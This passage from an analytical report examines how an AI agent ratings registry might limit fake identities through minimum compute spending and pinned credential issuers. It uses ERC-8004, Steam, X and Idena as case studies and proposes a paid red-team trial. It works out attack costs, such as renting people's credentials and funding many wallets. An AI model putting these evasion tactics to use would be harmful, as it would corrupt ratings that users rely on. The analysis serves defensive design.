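    reject unless issuer may make credential.claim
    reject unless receipt.key == credential.key == key
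    reject unless answer is (challenge, registry_name, month), signed by key
    reject unless credential.audience == registry_name
    reject if credential has expired or is on the revocation list

    reject unless receipt.month == month
    reject unless final_net_charge(receipt) >= minimum

    in a single database step:
        if key is already active for month: return "active"
        reject if receipt.number is in used_receipts
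        reject if active_count(issuer, credential.subject, month)
                  >= issuer.limit
        add receipt.number to used_receipts
        record key as active for issuer, credential.subject and month
    return "active"
```

The single database step, as in APEX, stops a company with one place left from filling it twice.

### Counting subjects without learning who they are

This rule shows the registry which company is behind each identity. To count a company's identities without learning its name, the registry can use nullifiers, the single-use marks that TokenProv and the private credit scheme use to detect reuse. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper about proving that someone is a real person without revealing who, describes a mark calculated from the credential and the name of the service. A credential always gives the same mark at one service, but its marks at different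 services look unrelated, so the services cannot use them to track the holder.

For the registry, the issuer could certify a secret value *k* for each company, and the company could calculate

mark = hash(*k*, registry name, month, *j*),

where *j* is a whole number from 1 up to the number of identities it may have. The company uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that a pinned issuer certified its secret, that it calculated the mark correctly, and that *j* is within the limit. The proof also has to include the agent's public key, so that nobody can copy it and use it for another agent. A company with a limit of two can produce only two different marks a month. A third identity would have to repeat one of them, and the registry would reject it.

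Including *j* prevents the registry from seeing that two identities belong to the same company. This protects the company's privacy but conflicts with Reid and colleagues' recommendation that other agents be able to see when several agents act for one person. Omitting *j* suits a ratings registry better, because all of a company's identities would then share a mark. The registry could count them and notice if they always gave the same ratings, but it would still not know the company's name.

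Including the month has a similar drawback. Changing the mark every month prevents the registry from following a company over time, but it also lets a banned company return the next month. A permanent mark lets the registry enforce the ban.

With this method, the issuer does not need to know which agents a company runs, because the company can make a proof for any agent's key. But the company can also lend out its places without asking the issuer. A company that loses its secret and gets a new one can also produce a new set of marks. *Personhood credentials* warns that an issuer cannot enforce its limit well if replacements are too easy to get. The issuer could make a company wait for a replacement until the old credential expires, but if marks are permanent, a banned company could still start again after the wait.

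### The combined limit

Let *S* be the operator's compute spending per period and *m* the minimum for each identity. Every identity needs its own spending of at least *m*, so the operator can have at most ⌊*S*/*m*⌋ identities, where the brackets mean rounding down. Let *p* be the number of subjects that the operator can enlist and *K* the number of identities allowed per subject. Every identity also needs one of these *pK* places. The number of identities *n* must satisfy both limits:

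*n* ≤ min(⌊*S*/*m*⌋, *pK*).

The company with the $30,000 bill could afford 1,500 identities at $20 each. Suppose the registry accepts a credential from any of three issuers, and each issuer allows two identities per subject. A subject can enrol with all three, so *K* is 6. If the company can enlist 40 subjects, it can have 240 identities, which would produce 49% of the ratings if there were also 250 honest agents.

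If each identity needs credentials from all three issuers, *K* falls to 2 and the operator can have only 80 identities, accounting for 24% of the ratings. If credentials from any two of the three are enough, *K* is 3 and the operator can have 120 identities, because a subject has six credentials and each identity uses two.

| Credentials required | *K* | Identities from 40 subjects | Share of ratings among 250 honest agents |
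|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 6 | 240 | 49% |
| Any two of three | 3 | 120 | 32% |
| All three | 2 | 80 | 24% |

The attacker who needs 251 false identities to win the $50,000 badge would have to enlist 42 subjects if the registry requires only one credential, and 126 if it requires all three.

The formula also shows when raising the minimum spend is pointless. With *pK* at 240, doubling the minimum to $40 would not affect this operator, which could still afford far more than 240 identities. Only a minimum above $125 a month would reduce that number, and many hobbyists would have left by then. For an attacker with 40 subjects and only $2,000 a month, spending is the tighter limit, allowing 100 identities at the $20 minimum.

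The value of *p* may differ greatly between issuers. Suppose the three issuers are a company register, a bank and a software marketplace that accepts any working email address. If forming a company costs $100 and an email address costs 10 cents, an identity costs $50 through the register and 5 cents through the marketplace. When any one credential is enough, the cheapest issuer determines the attacker's cost, however strict the others are. An attacker who needs 1,000 identities will ignore the register and the bank and pay $50 for 500 email addresses.

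Requiring all three credentials solves this problem but turns away more honest operators. If each issuer accepted 80% of them, and the issuers' refusals were independent, 99% could get at least one credential but only 51% could get all three.

*Personhood credentials* suggests two ways to accept several issuers without letting each subject enrol with all of them. The registry could choose issuers that serve different groups, such as the residents of different states. Or issuers that rely on the same identity card could privately check whether someone has already used that card with another issuer. If either method worked perfectly, *K* would stay at 2 even though a credential from any one issuer would be enough.

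### Issuer power, exclusion and surveillance

If a registry accepts only one issuer, that issuer can shut an operator out by refusing or revoking a credential. It can also raise its prices, because operators have no alternative. This problem is harder to avoid with agents because the usual proofs of uniqueness rely on a person's body or social connections, which an agent does not have. Xia and colleagues say that enforcing uniqueness among agents without putting all trust in a single registrar is an open problem.

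*Personhood credentials* recommends accepting several issuers, each with its own limit. A person could then have a few credentials, but not hundreds. In the example, accepting three issuers instead of one raises the operator's maximum from 80 identities to 240. The registry may accept this increase if having more issuers protects honest operators from one issuer's mistakes. The registry should also give an operator time to appeal or find another issuer before a revocation removes its agents, unless there is evidence of an attack.

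Strict issuers exclude people who have done nothing wrong. About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to *Personhood credentials*. Requiring a company credential also excludes hobbyists. The registry could admit agents without a credential but not count their ratings, so that their operators could at least use the service.

Issuers may also learn a lot about the operators they vouch for. If the registry checks each credential with the issuer, the issuer can build a record of where and when a company uses its agents. The registry can avoid this by downloading the whole revocation list. An issuer can also record that someone has used an identity document to enrol without recording which credential they received. It can still refuse a second enrolment, but if the holder reports a theft, it may not know which credential to revoke. If credentials expire monthly, a thief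 could use the stolen one for up to a month.

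## Finding out whether the requirement works in practice

If the registry requires credentials from all three of its issuers, an operator who can enlist 40 companies should get at most 80 identities. The operator may get more if an issuer enrols the same company twice or a provider secretly refunds the compute spending. The registry can look for signs of this in its own records, and other services that charge for accounts offer some guidance, but measuring how many false identities get through would require a trial with paid attackers.

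### What the registry can measure

The registry can most easily count how many identities each known operator holds. Companies may declare which agents they run, and identities that use the same company's credential carry a shared mark. The registry should look at the largest holdings rather than the average, because if 1,000 operators hold one identity each and another holds 500, the average is still only about 1.5. The count misses any operator who hides its holdings by spreading them across separate companies.

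Shared funding can reveal some of those operators, since identities that pay from the same card, bank account or cryptocurrency address may have the same operator. But they may instead belong to unrelated customers of one reseller, and an attacker can avoid detection by paying from many prepaid cards.

Another sign is a cluster of identities that spend just above the minimum. Suppose 400 identities spend between $20 and $21 a month and only 30 spend between $21 and $22. The registry could raise the minimum to $25 and see whether the cluster moves. If it does, those operators are spending only because of the rule. Some may be attackers, but others will be hobbyists who buy extra output to qualify. An operator with a large compute bill can also avoid the cluster by splitting the bill unevenly across identities. If applicants prove only that they spent at least $20, the registry cannot see the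 pattern and would have to ask providers how many certified customers fall into each spending band.

The market price of an admitted identity reflects every method of getting one, including methods the registry has not thought of. If sellers offer identities for $4 a month when the minimum spend is $20, they have probably recovered most of the spend or stolen the accounts. The registry should buy a few to check that sellers deliver working identities. A high price is weaker evidence of security, because an attacker who makes identities in bulk may pay much less than a retail buyer. Prices of phone-verified accounts on other services are also a poor guide, because they reflect the cost of passing a phone check once, while the registry requires new spending every month.

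The registry also needs to know how many honest operators the requirements keep out. It can investigate a sample of refusals by hand, but that misses operators who read the requirements and never apply. To estimate their number, it could invite two random groups of known honest operators, waive the spending minimum for one group, and compare how many in each join.

### ERC-8004, a public registry without either control

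ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries of AI agents on blockchains. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except the agent's owner or authorised operators can rate it. Registering and rating each cost only a transaction fee, so these registries resemble the invented registry before it adopted either control. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* examined all 173,473 registrations and every rating on three blockchains from the launch in January 2026 to 13 May 2026.

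| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
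| Rated agents left with no ratings if those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Few of the registered agents appeared to be working. The study counted an agent as functional if its registration file was valid and listed at least one service. It did not test whether the services ran, so the true shares may be lower than the reported 3%, 4% and 15%. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had never linked to a registration file.

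Counting identities per owner was sometimes misleading. On Ethereum, 446 batch transactions created 15,607 agents, nearly half the total, and the top 1% of wallets held 58.5% of all agents. But a large holding may be temporary. On Base, an account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Ownership on BNB Smart Chain looked much more even, with the top 1% of wallets holding 12.1% of agents, but one operator can use many wallets.

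Manipulating a score cost almost nothing, because a single rating of 100 was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of one rating. The registries also accepted ratings far outside the usual scale. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to zero.

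These figures do not show how much a higher price would help. A rating on Ethereum cost about 20 times as much as one on Base, and the study flagged a much smaller share of Ethereum's ratings. But BNB Smart Chain, where a rating cost slightly more than on Base, had the highest share of flagged ratings and the lowest share of flagged reviewers. The three blockchains also had different users and platforms, and even the highest price was less than six cents.

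### How the study flagged reviewers

A new blockchain address usually needs some of that blockchain's currency to pay transaction fees. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* looked up which address first sent this currency to each reviewer, then traced the funding back to its source. It flagged reviewers who shared a source, including reviewers on different blockchains funded by the same address.

This method can link strangers, because two people who withdraw money from the same cryptocurrency exchange may receive it from the same address. The study excluded smart contracts (programs on the blockchain) as common sources, but it does not describe a similar exclusion for exchanges. The method can also miss an attacker who funds each reviewer from a different source. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe the flagged reviewers as participants in "candidate coordinated campaigns".

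The behaviour of some large groups supports the suspicion. On BNB Smart Chain, one address had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, about three-quarters of all the ratings there. They gave the same score, 70, in 73% of their ratings, which 20 unrelated customers of an exchange would be unlikely to do.

On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 then made no further transactions. Linking wallets by funding source alone would have missed this group, because that method excluded smart contracts. The researchers found the group by tracing who had called the contract. The evidence of coordination is strong for groups like these, but the overall percentages could be too high or too low.

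Coordinated reviewers can lower scores as well as inflate them. After the researchers removed the flagged ratings, the median score of agents that still had ratings fell by 11 points on Ethereum, which fits an attempt to promote those agents. On BNB Smart Chain it rose by 9.1 points, so the flagged reviewers there had mostly lowered scores. They may have been attacking competitors, or running an automated rating service that used many addresses.

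### Payment proofs that nobody checked

On Base, the study flagged 713 of the 770 ratings that came with a proof of payment, the same 92.6% as for ratings without any evidence. Reviewers supplied the proofs themselves, and the registry neither checked them nor required a minimum amount, so this result does not show whether making reviewers pay would stop false identities.

The researchers matched 669 proofs of payment to real transfers of USDC, a digital currency pegged to the dollar. All but one of the transfers went to a single escrow account, which holds customers' money for every job on one marketplace until the work is done. A transfer into that account does not identify the agent who will receive the money, so it cannot prove that the reviewer paid the agent they rated.

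The finding therefore shows that an unchecked claim of payment is not evidence that a reviewer is independent. It does not show what would happen if the registry verified each payment, required $20 and counted it only once. The study also found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had made a payment of the relevant kind to anyone, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. A minimum spend would therefore have changed the conditions for nearly all reviewers, but the data cannot show how many of the flagged reviewers would have paid it.

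### What the study recommends

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends that the standard define a single test of whether an agent is live, and that search tools hide agents that fail it. It also recommends that the registry enforce a fixed scale for each type of rating, combine ratings using a median or a trimmed mean, and limit each reviewer's influence. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Each rating should refer to a verifiable payment or task, or the registry should at least report ratings with and without this evidence separately.

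The remaining recommendations resemble a minimum spend and issuer credentials. Influencing a score should cost more when more value is at stake, either by requiring a deposit that a reviewer can lose or by giving more weight to reviewers with more settled payments. The registry should also limit the influence of each person or organisation rather than each address. It could do this by grouping reviewers by shared funding or attested identity.

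The researchers leave testing these changes to future work. Weighting reviewers by payments would reward circular spending unless the registry checked who received the money. Grouping reviewers by source of funds could make thousands of unrelated exchange customers share one reviewer's allowance.

### Steam's $5 threshold

According to Steam Support's *Limited User Accounts*, an account on Steam, Valve's online games store, must meet a one-off minimum spend of $5 before it can use certain features that spammers and scammers often abuse. SiliconANGLE (2015) reported that these features included trading on Steam's market, posting frequently in discussions and using chat in a browser or on a phone. Adding $5 to the account's wallet met the requirement, but activating a game bought in a shop did not.

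Rock Paper Shotgun suggested that gift copies of games had become too cheap to keep abusers out under the previous rule. Valve explained that malicious users typically used accounts that had spent nothing, so they risked little by misbehaving. Valve gave no figures for spam before and after the change, so its explanation supports the reasoning behind the threshold but does not show how well the threshold worked.

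A purchase history doesn't guarantee that an account is legitimate. Steam marks an account as trusted if it has a transaction more than 90 days old and no chargebacks. But in its Steamworks documentation, Valve warns game developers that someone may have hijacked such an account, or "baked" it with a cheap purchase to make it look legitimate.

An account also has to meet Steam's spending threshold only once, so an attacker who keeps an account for five years pays about eight cents a month for it. The net cost may be even lower, because the attacker can spend the money added to a wallet on games they want.

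### Paid verification on X

Twitter, now X, began selling "verified" status for $7.99 a month on 9 November 2022. Staff had previously checked that a verified account belonged to the person or organisation it named. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) describes a spike in impersonations after the change, including accounts posing as the basketball player LeBron James and the drug company Eli Lilly. The company paused sales after two days. When it resumed them in December, buyers needed a verified phone number and an account at least 90 days old.

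A fee meant to make 1,000 accounts expensive does little to deter an impersonator who needs only one. But the company also relaxed its identity checks when it introduced the fee, so the spike does not show the effect of the fee alone.

Even after X added checks, verified status meant only that an account had a verifiable phone number and a credit card, and that X had not detected it impersonating anyone. The European Commission estimated that staff spent an average of at most 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It also cited a survey in which more than half of respondents wrongly believed the badge still required proof of identity. X objected that the sample was small and American and that the survey took place soon after the change. The Commission replied that the survey was one of many pieces of evidence.

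The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for the misleading badge and for breaking rules on advertising records and researchers' access to data. The law does not require platforms to verify users, as Poland's communications regulator, UKE, notes in *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025). Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that X had proposed changes to the badge (*Musk's X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says*, 2026). X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and Cook and Chan reported in September that the US government had applied to support X's challenge (*EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026).

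X told the Commission that it introduced the policy to reduce fake and untrustworthy accounts. The finding against X concerns what the badge led people to believe, so it would stand whether or not the fee reduced the number of accounts per operator. The finding is still relevant to the registry, because users could make the same mistake about any agent the registry labels "verified".

### Spending thresholds in cryptocurrency giveaways

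Some cryptocurrency projects give free tokens to accounts whose past activity reached a threshold. The public record of transactions could let researchers see how many accounts clustered just above the threshold, and which of them shared a source of funds. They would have to distinguish the money an account spent from the money it moved. If a project requires $10,000 of trading and each trade costs 0.1% in fees, an attacker can trade the same $1,000 ten times and lose only $10. The tokens may also be worth far more than a vote in the registry, so a threshold that fails to protect a giveaway might still protect the ratings.

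### A trial of both controls together

No published trial appears to have combined a minimum spend with pinned issuers. Maleki and colleagues tested recurring computation without credentials, while Tertulino and colleagues tested credentials without a spending requirement. The latter group tried most attacks on signed credentials, such as using another issuer's key, only once each. Their tests showed that the software applied its rules, but did not measure how easily an attacker could persuade a real issuer to sign a credential.

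*Trust Without Trusting* (2026) proposes a similar combination for agents that vouch for one another. The scheme charges for each verification, penalises agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three different fields, and keeps an operator's violations on record when an agent registers again. The paper describes its thresholds as rules of thumb from an early, small-scale stage and calls their performance under attack an open question.

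A direct test could run four copies of the registry for six months. One would have neither control, one would require at least $20 of compute spending a month, one would require credentials from pinned issuers, and one would require both. The copies would be separate because attackers would choose the easiest way in if all the rules operated in a single registry. The organisers would recruit honest operators, confirm that they were separate people or companies, and assign them to the copies at random. The agents would rate invented services so that false ratings harmed nobody.

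The organisers would also pay teams to attack each copy. Each team would get a budget, keep whatever it didn't spend, and earn a reward that grew with its share of the ratings. Teams would then have a reason to stop if false identities cost more than they earned, so the attacks would test the deterrence calculation as well as the software.

The teams should have different resources. Suppose Team A already spends $30,000 a month on compute and can enlist 20 companies, while Team B spends only $2,000 a month but can enlist 200. If each company is allowed two identities, the combined limit should produce the following maximums.

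| Copy of the registry | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither control | No limit | No limit |
| $20 minimum only | 1,500 | 100 |
| Credentials only | 40 | 400 |
| Both controls | 40 | 100 |

If a team exceeded its maximum, either a check failed or one of the assumptions was wrong. For example, if Team B resold its model output and recovered 90% of its spending, each identity would cost it only $2 a month, and $2,000 a month would support 1,000 identities. The credentials would still limit it to 400. The organisers therefore need to record what each team gets back as well as what it pays. Teams should be free, within the law, to seek rebates from providers, borrow companies' credentials, buy admitted identities and change their methods every month.

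The trial should also include a short run in which the rule has a deliberate flaw. The organisers could leave the identity's key out of the receipts, so that one receipt could support many identities. If the teams missed a flaw this serious, their failure to beat the real rule would be weak evidence that it works.

Each team counts as one observation however many identities it creates, so five teams with 100 identities each provide only five independent results. The organisers would therefore need many teams to compare the four copies reliably. With about 200 honest applicants in each copy, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in their application success rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% significance level.

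Auditors who do not know which identities are false should then look for shared funding and for spending just above the minimum. Comparing the identities they flag with those known to be false would show how far the registry can rely on these signs. For example, if the check for shared funding caught 80% of false identities and wrongly flagged 5% of honest ones, then in a registry of 1,000 identities, 20 of them false, it would flag 16 false identities and 49 honest ones. If the registry removed every flagged identity, about three-quarters of those removed would be honest.

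## Why passing does not show one human or one organisation

In the proposed trial, Team A could hold 40 identities even if both controls worked perfectly. Each identity would have paid its $20 and would hold a credential from a pinned issuer. A user who came across one of them might reason, "This identity paid and holds a credential, so a distinct person stands behind it." That conclusion depends on premises that the registry's checks don't establish:

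- **A person made the payment.** The receipt shows a charge to an account, and an agent may have used the account by itself.
- **The payer paid for no other identity.** The registry counts each receipt once, but one person can buy 40 receipts.
- **The credential describes the payer.** It may describe a company, or someone who never saw the bill.
- **Its subject has no other credential.** The subject may have enrolled with several issuers, or have several places with one.
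- **Its subject controls the identity now.** The subject may have handed the key to somebody else after enrolling.

### Payments from anyone, or from an agent

The $20 payment doesn't show who supplied the money, which may come from an employer, a client or an attacker who pays for 40 people at once. The provider knows who opened the account, but even a correct name doesn't reveal how many other accounts that person funds.

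The payment may not need anyone's attention either. *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026), a working paper from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed payments started by agents since December 2025. Google's payment protocol for agents lets a user confirm each purchase or approve rules in advance that let the agent pay alone. An agent with a budget could therefore renew 40 identities every month without its operator's attention. Honest operators will want the same convenience, so an unattended payment is not a sign of an attack.

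### A real person, a unique person and the person in control

Suppose a student enrols with an issuer in person, then gives her key to an operator for a monthly payment. She is a real person, and the issuer has enrolled her only once, but the operator decides what the identity does. A hobbyist who personally runs six agents under credentials from three issuers is a real person who controls all six, but is counted six times.

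Each property needs its own check. An issuer can establish that someone is real by meeting them, and that they are unique among its own customers by comparing them with everyone it has already enrolled. Neither check shows who holds the key a month later. Signing the registry's fresh random message proves only that the signer has the key.

*Personhood credentials* proposes a credential that covers the first two properties, because an issuer gives each eligible person at most one. The proposal assumes that AI systems cannot pass as a person offline and cannot break modern cryptography. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make the second assumption less certain.

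Such a credential limits how many identities each person can have at one issuer, which no payment can do. It can also show that several agents act for one person without revealing who that person is. Without this, a buyer might send five agents to make low offers for an item so that the seller thinks it is worth less. If the agents share a mark, the seller can see that the offers come from one source, and the marketplace can suspend the person instead of a single agent.

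However, the credential does not ensure that its holder is the one using the account. *Personhood credentials* acknowledges that people may hand verified accounts to AI agents after signing up, and that a service may have difficulty noticing. The paper recommends expiry dates or regular checks that the original holder still has the credential. Those checks make it harder to keep someone else's credential for long, but a holder who is being paid can return for each one.

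### The Clear Human Web's cap on identities

*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) describes how such a proof could reach ordinary websites. By December 2026, EU countries must offer residents a digital identity wallet containing identification data unique to each person within the country. The person shows this data to an issuer, which signs *k* tokens without seeing them. The person's browser later spends one token to open a session at a website. The token shows that a person vouched for the browser, but not who that person is.

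The tokens expire when the issuer changes its signing key. Until then, the number of sessions *N* that one person can open at one website is limited to

*N* ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ,

where *k*ᵢ is the number of tokens from issuer *i*, added up over all the issuers that the website accepts. With three issuers and two tokens from each, the maximum is six.

This limit requires every issuer to be honest and each person to have only one pseudonym at each issuer. Current wallet rules don't limit people to one. A user can hold several pseudonyms at one issuer, delete one and create another, or have more than one wallet. Someone who enrolled under 20 pseudonyms would get 20 times as many tokens.

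The cap is also loose because the issuer cannot see where people spend their tokens, so *k* has to cover every website a person visits. Someone who opens 20 sessions a day needs 140 tokens a week. If the issuer changes its key weekly, that person could spend all 140 at one website and appear there as 140 visitors.

Porcelli's eventual design would reduce *k* to one by giving each person a single pseudonym per website, calculated from the identification data inside a zero-knowledge proof. The ratings registry would need this version to recognise returning raters, but no released wallet supports it. Even then, the website could not tell whether the person was present, because Porcelli deliberately lets people delegate their tokens to programs. Nor could it distinguish a rented token from a delegated one.

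### How 23 entities came to control two-fifths of Idena

Porcelli cites Idena as a warning. This blockchain was launched in 2019 to give each person one account, but 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of its accounts by May 2022, according to *The Silent Strings of Proof of Personhood* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024).

Idena tested all its users at the same moment, every one to three weeks. Each user had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles, so according to anecdotal estimates, one person could keep at most two or three accounts. Bots did not succeed in creating fake accounts during the period studied, but operators recruited real people to solve the puzzles and took control of their accounts. Each account earned only $2 to $14 a round, for about 30 minutes' work.

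In March 2021 Idena began to let accounts join a pool openly, which made many of these arrangements visible. Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 pools that had ever held more than 100 accounts. With minor exceptions, every pool showed signs that its operator had the members' keys, such as accounts acting simultaneously or in sequence and earnings flowing to the operator. The researchers counted pools with financial ties as one entity, which left 23 entities. In May 2022 these entities held about 40% of all accounts, including about 19% held by three of them, and controlled how about 48% of the rewards were distributed.

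Pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the total, and the true concentration may have been higher, because the count leaves out smaller pools and any financial ties that the researchers missed. It is less certain that the members were "puppets", as Ohlhaver and colleagues call them. The researchers infer this partly from the lack of complaints, since people who had knowingly hired someone to manage their accounts would probably have had some public disputes. The evidence that operators controlled the accounts is stronger, and this control is what matters for counting identities.

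Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and both Nikulin and Berman hold its tokens. They therefore had an interest in judging the original design more favourably than they did, although their findings also help to justify the redesign that replaced it in May 2022.

The pools had much less influence over votes because Idena gave each pool one vote, however many accounts it contained. The large pools had 61% of accounts but about 2.4% of the votes. Accounts outside pools made up 27% of the total and had about 89% of the votes. A registry could similarly give one vote to each declared operator, but an operator that wanted more votes would have a reason not to declare its pool.

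### The price of someone else's credential

A person will rent out a credential if the payment exceeds what the credential is worth to them, including any risk of losing it. An operator will rent it if the extra identity brings in more than the rent plus the minimum compute spend.

An attacker needs 251 identities for the $50,000 badge. At $20 a month each, compute costs $30,120 over six months, which leaves $19,880 to rent identities from people. If each person can supply one identity, the attacker can offer up to $79 per person, or about $13 a month, before the attack loses money. That may be enough, given what Idena's users accepted.

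With *k* = 1, someone who rents out their only identity on a website cannot use that website themselves. This deters people who value the website, but most people have never rated a translation tool for agents and would lose nothing by renting out their identity on a website that collects such ratings. The attacker will look for these people first. A limit on identities per person therefore determines how many people the attacker has to pay, but not how much each of them will charge.

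Buying a credential is riskier than renting one, because the seller may take it back. Idena increased this risk by locking 20% of an account's earnings inside it. Anyone with the key could withdraw the money, which cancelled the account's verified status. A seller could therefore take the buyer's payment and then empty the account. A renter who pays round by round has less to lose, so Idena's defence discouraged sales of accounts but did not prevent the pools.

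AI agents can be customers in this market. Porcelli cites a study by Mehta of a marketplace where AI agents post jobs for human workers, with about a third of the jobs posted through automated channels. Some jobs involved getting around identity checks, and the median payment was $25.

### Charging in human attention

A registry could instead require a person's attention in every period. In *Human Challenge Oracle*, Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026) propose short tasks that each identity must complete before a deadline. Each answer counts for one identity and one period. If an attacker has *m* people who can each complete τ tasks per period, and machines almost always fail the tasks, the attacker can keep at most *m*τ identities active.

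The test limits how many identities one person can hold, but that limit, τ, could be large. Participants took about 12 seconds to complete a reasoning task, so one worker could complete about 2,400 in an eight-hour day if the registry let identities take their tasks at different times. To bring τ close to one, everyone would have to take the test at the same time, as in Idena.

*Proof of Commitment* (2026), by the same researchers, uses these tasks to decide how much influence each participant has in running a blockchain. They say the scheme does not guarantee one identity per person and cannot fully prevent people from selling or delegating identities. An attacker may also hire workers. The scheme is meant to make an attacker's costs grow with the number of identities, as a minimum spend does.

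Both schemes need tasks that people can do and machines cannot. Maleki and colleagues tested four kinds of these tasks on 30 people and an unspecified set of public vision-language models.

| Task | People who succeeded | Models that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Matching distorted images | 92% | 12% |
| Short reasoning problems | 85% | 18% |
| Reading a phrase aloud or moving on request | 100% | About 0% |
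| Following moving objects | 95% | About 0% |

These gaps are smaller than the proof requires. The proof is based on machines having a negligible chance of success, but a model that succeeded 18% of the time could keep about 180 of 1,000 identities active with no human help. Honest participants would fail 15% of their attempts. Giving everyone a second try would help both honest participants and models pass.

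Slow responses also explain many of the models' failures. The models averaged 18 seconds to match images and 22 seconds to reason, so faster models might succeed without reasoning any better. The near-zero score for speech and movement may be partly due to the test's design, since vision-language models normally reply in text. *Personhood credentials* had already warned in 2024 that software could imitate a person's voice from very little data.

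Such gaps may not last. Porcelli cites one program that passes every reCAPTCHA v2 picture challenge in no more attempts than a person needs, and another that is more accurate than people on most visual-reasoning puzzle benchmarks. In another study, agents failed tests that required a realistic interface and a valid record of actions, but Porcelli also cites an adaptive solver that recovers from each new defence within months.

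These results concern other puzzles, so they do not rule out every task suggested by Maleki and colleagues, who recommend changing the tasks as machines improve. But if solvers catch up within months, a registry might have to replace its tasks several times a year, and it would not learn that a task had failed until attackers had begun to pass it.

### What a company credential certifies

Counting organisations raises similar problems. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) is a code that distinguishes one legal entity from another in business and financial records. It also exists as a digital credential, the vLEI. According to GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)*, others can use the credential to check by computer which legal entity a person represents, and that person's authority and role.

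A vLEI could therefore show the registry that a company exists and that an authorised person acts for it. *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?* (Kech, 2026) argues that businesses need such proof at machine speed, because the law already assigns responsibility for what agents do. GLEIF's working paper proposes adding Agent Mandate Credentials, which would state what an agent may do and for whom.

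These credentials are designed to make a company answerable for all its agents, however many it has. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups and often to exist only briefly, so companies may need to issue and revoke mandates "on the fly". A registry that counted mandates would let each company choose how many identities it has, so the registry would have to count companies instead.

However, one owner can have many companies. In the earlier example, forming a company cost $100, and the attacker needed 126 companies to win the badge under the strictest credential rule. The companies would cost $12,600 and the compute $30,120, for a total of $42,720. The badge is worth $50,000, so the attack would still be profitable if the other issuers charged little.

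### What ownership records add

The LEI system also records who owns whom. A company reports its direct and ultimate parents, the companies that include its results in their consolidated accounts. If the registry allowed two identities per ultimate parent instead of two per company, a group with 30 subsidiaries would get two identities instead of 60.

The records identify corporate groups much better than individual owners. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025) reports that 135,451 LEIs, about 4% of the total, had a valid parent on record in October 2025. Yet 93% had "complete" parent information, because a company can complete its record by giving an accepted reason for not naming a parent. GLEIF's *Level 2 Data* lists three: the company has no parent, its parent has no LEI, or it has opted out for exceptional reasons.

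Many companies have no parent company. The reasons listed in *Definitions of the reasons for opting out of reporting parent relationships* include being run by individuals with no other company in between, so an attacker who personally owns 126 companies could truthfully give this reason for every one. All 126 records would be complete, but none would show a common parent.

A company can also control investment funds without being their parent company. The LEI system listed 150,774 funds in October 2025, and one management company may run many of them without consolidating their accounts. The system records fund managers separately, so the registry would have to check those records too.

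The number of accounts with a compute provider is a poor guide to the number of organisations. One company can open an account for each department, while a reseller may buy model use for 60 unrelated firms through a single account. If the registry allows one identity per account, the company gets several identities and the reseller's 60 customers have to share one.

| What the registry counts | Who gets too many identities | Who gets too few |
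|---|---|---|
| Paying accounts | A company with an account for each department | Firms that buy through one reseller |
| Legal entities | A person who owns many companies | Separate clients of one company that runs agents for them |
| Ultimate parents | A person who owns companies directly | Subsidiaries that operate independently |
| Personhood credentials | A person who enrols with several issuers or rents from others | People whom no issuer will enrol |

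### The case for accepting less than uniqueness

To guarantee one identity per person, a registry would need a single issuer for everybody, or issuers that could check one another's enrolments. A single issuer could shut people out, and *Personhood credentials* warns that a hostile government might do this to dissidents. In Porcelli's design, a government can stop someone's supply of tokens by revoking their identification data. If the government also runs the issuer, it knows who collects tokens, but not which websites they visit.

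People also have good reasons to keep more than one name. A developer may want to rate some services for an employer and criticise others privately. If the registry gives each person one permanent mark, anyone who connects the developer to one rating can find all the others. Two or three identities would let the developer keep the roles separate. *Personhood credentials* leaves open whether people should have a right to several verified pseudonyms for some purposes.

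Requiring strict proof would exclude many people. About 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, according to *Personhood credentials*. Porcelli's design excludes people who live outside the EU and those without a personal device that can run the wallet. Making verification optional avoids banning them, but other users may then distrust anyone who hasn't verified.

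A looser limit may do the registry little harm. Among 250 honest agents, a person with one extra identity would supply 0.4% of the ratings, and a person with six would supply 2.3%. The difference matters more when an attacker recruits others. The attacker needs 251 people to win the badge if each has one identity, but only 42 if each has six. The registry could therefore accept credentials from several issuers for ordinary ratings, but count only one issuer's credentials when it awards the badge.

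## Why passing does not show one model or an independent operator

A registry's 250 honest raters may not supply 250 separate judgements, which may matter even if the registry tolerates a few identities per person. A hundred of them may use the same model, or one company may direct a hundred through employees who each enrolled in their own name. Neither the minimum spend nor the credentials would reveal this.

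### The model on the receipt and the model in use

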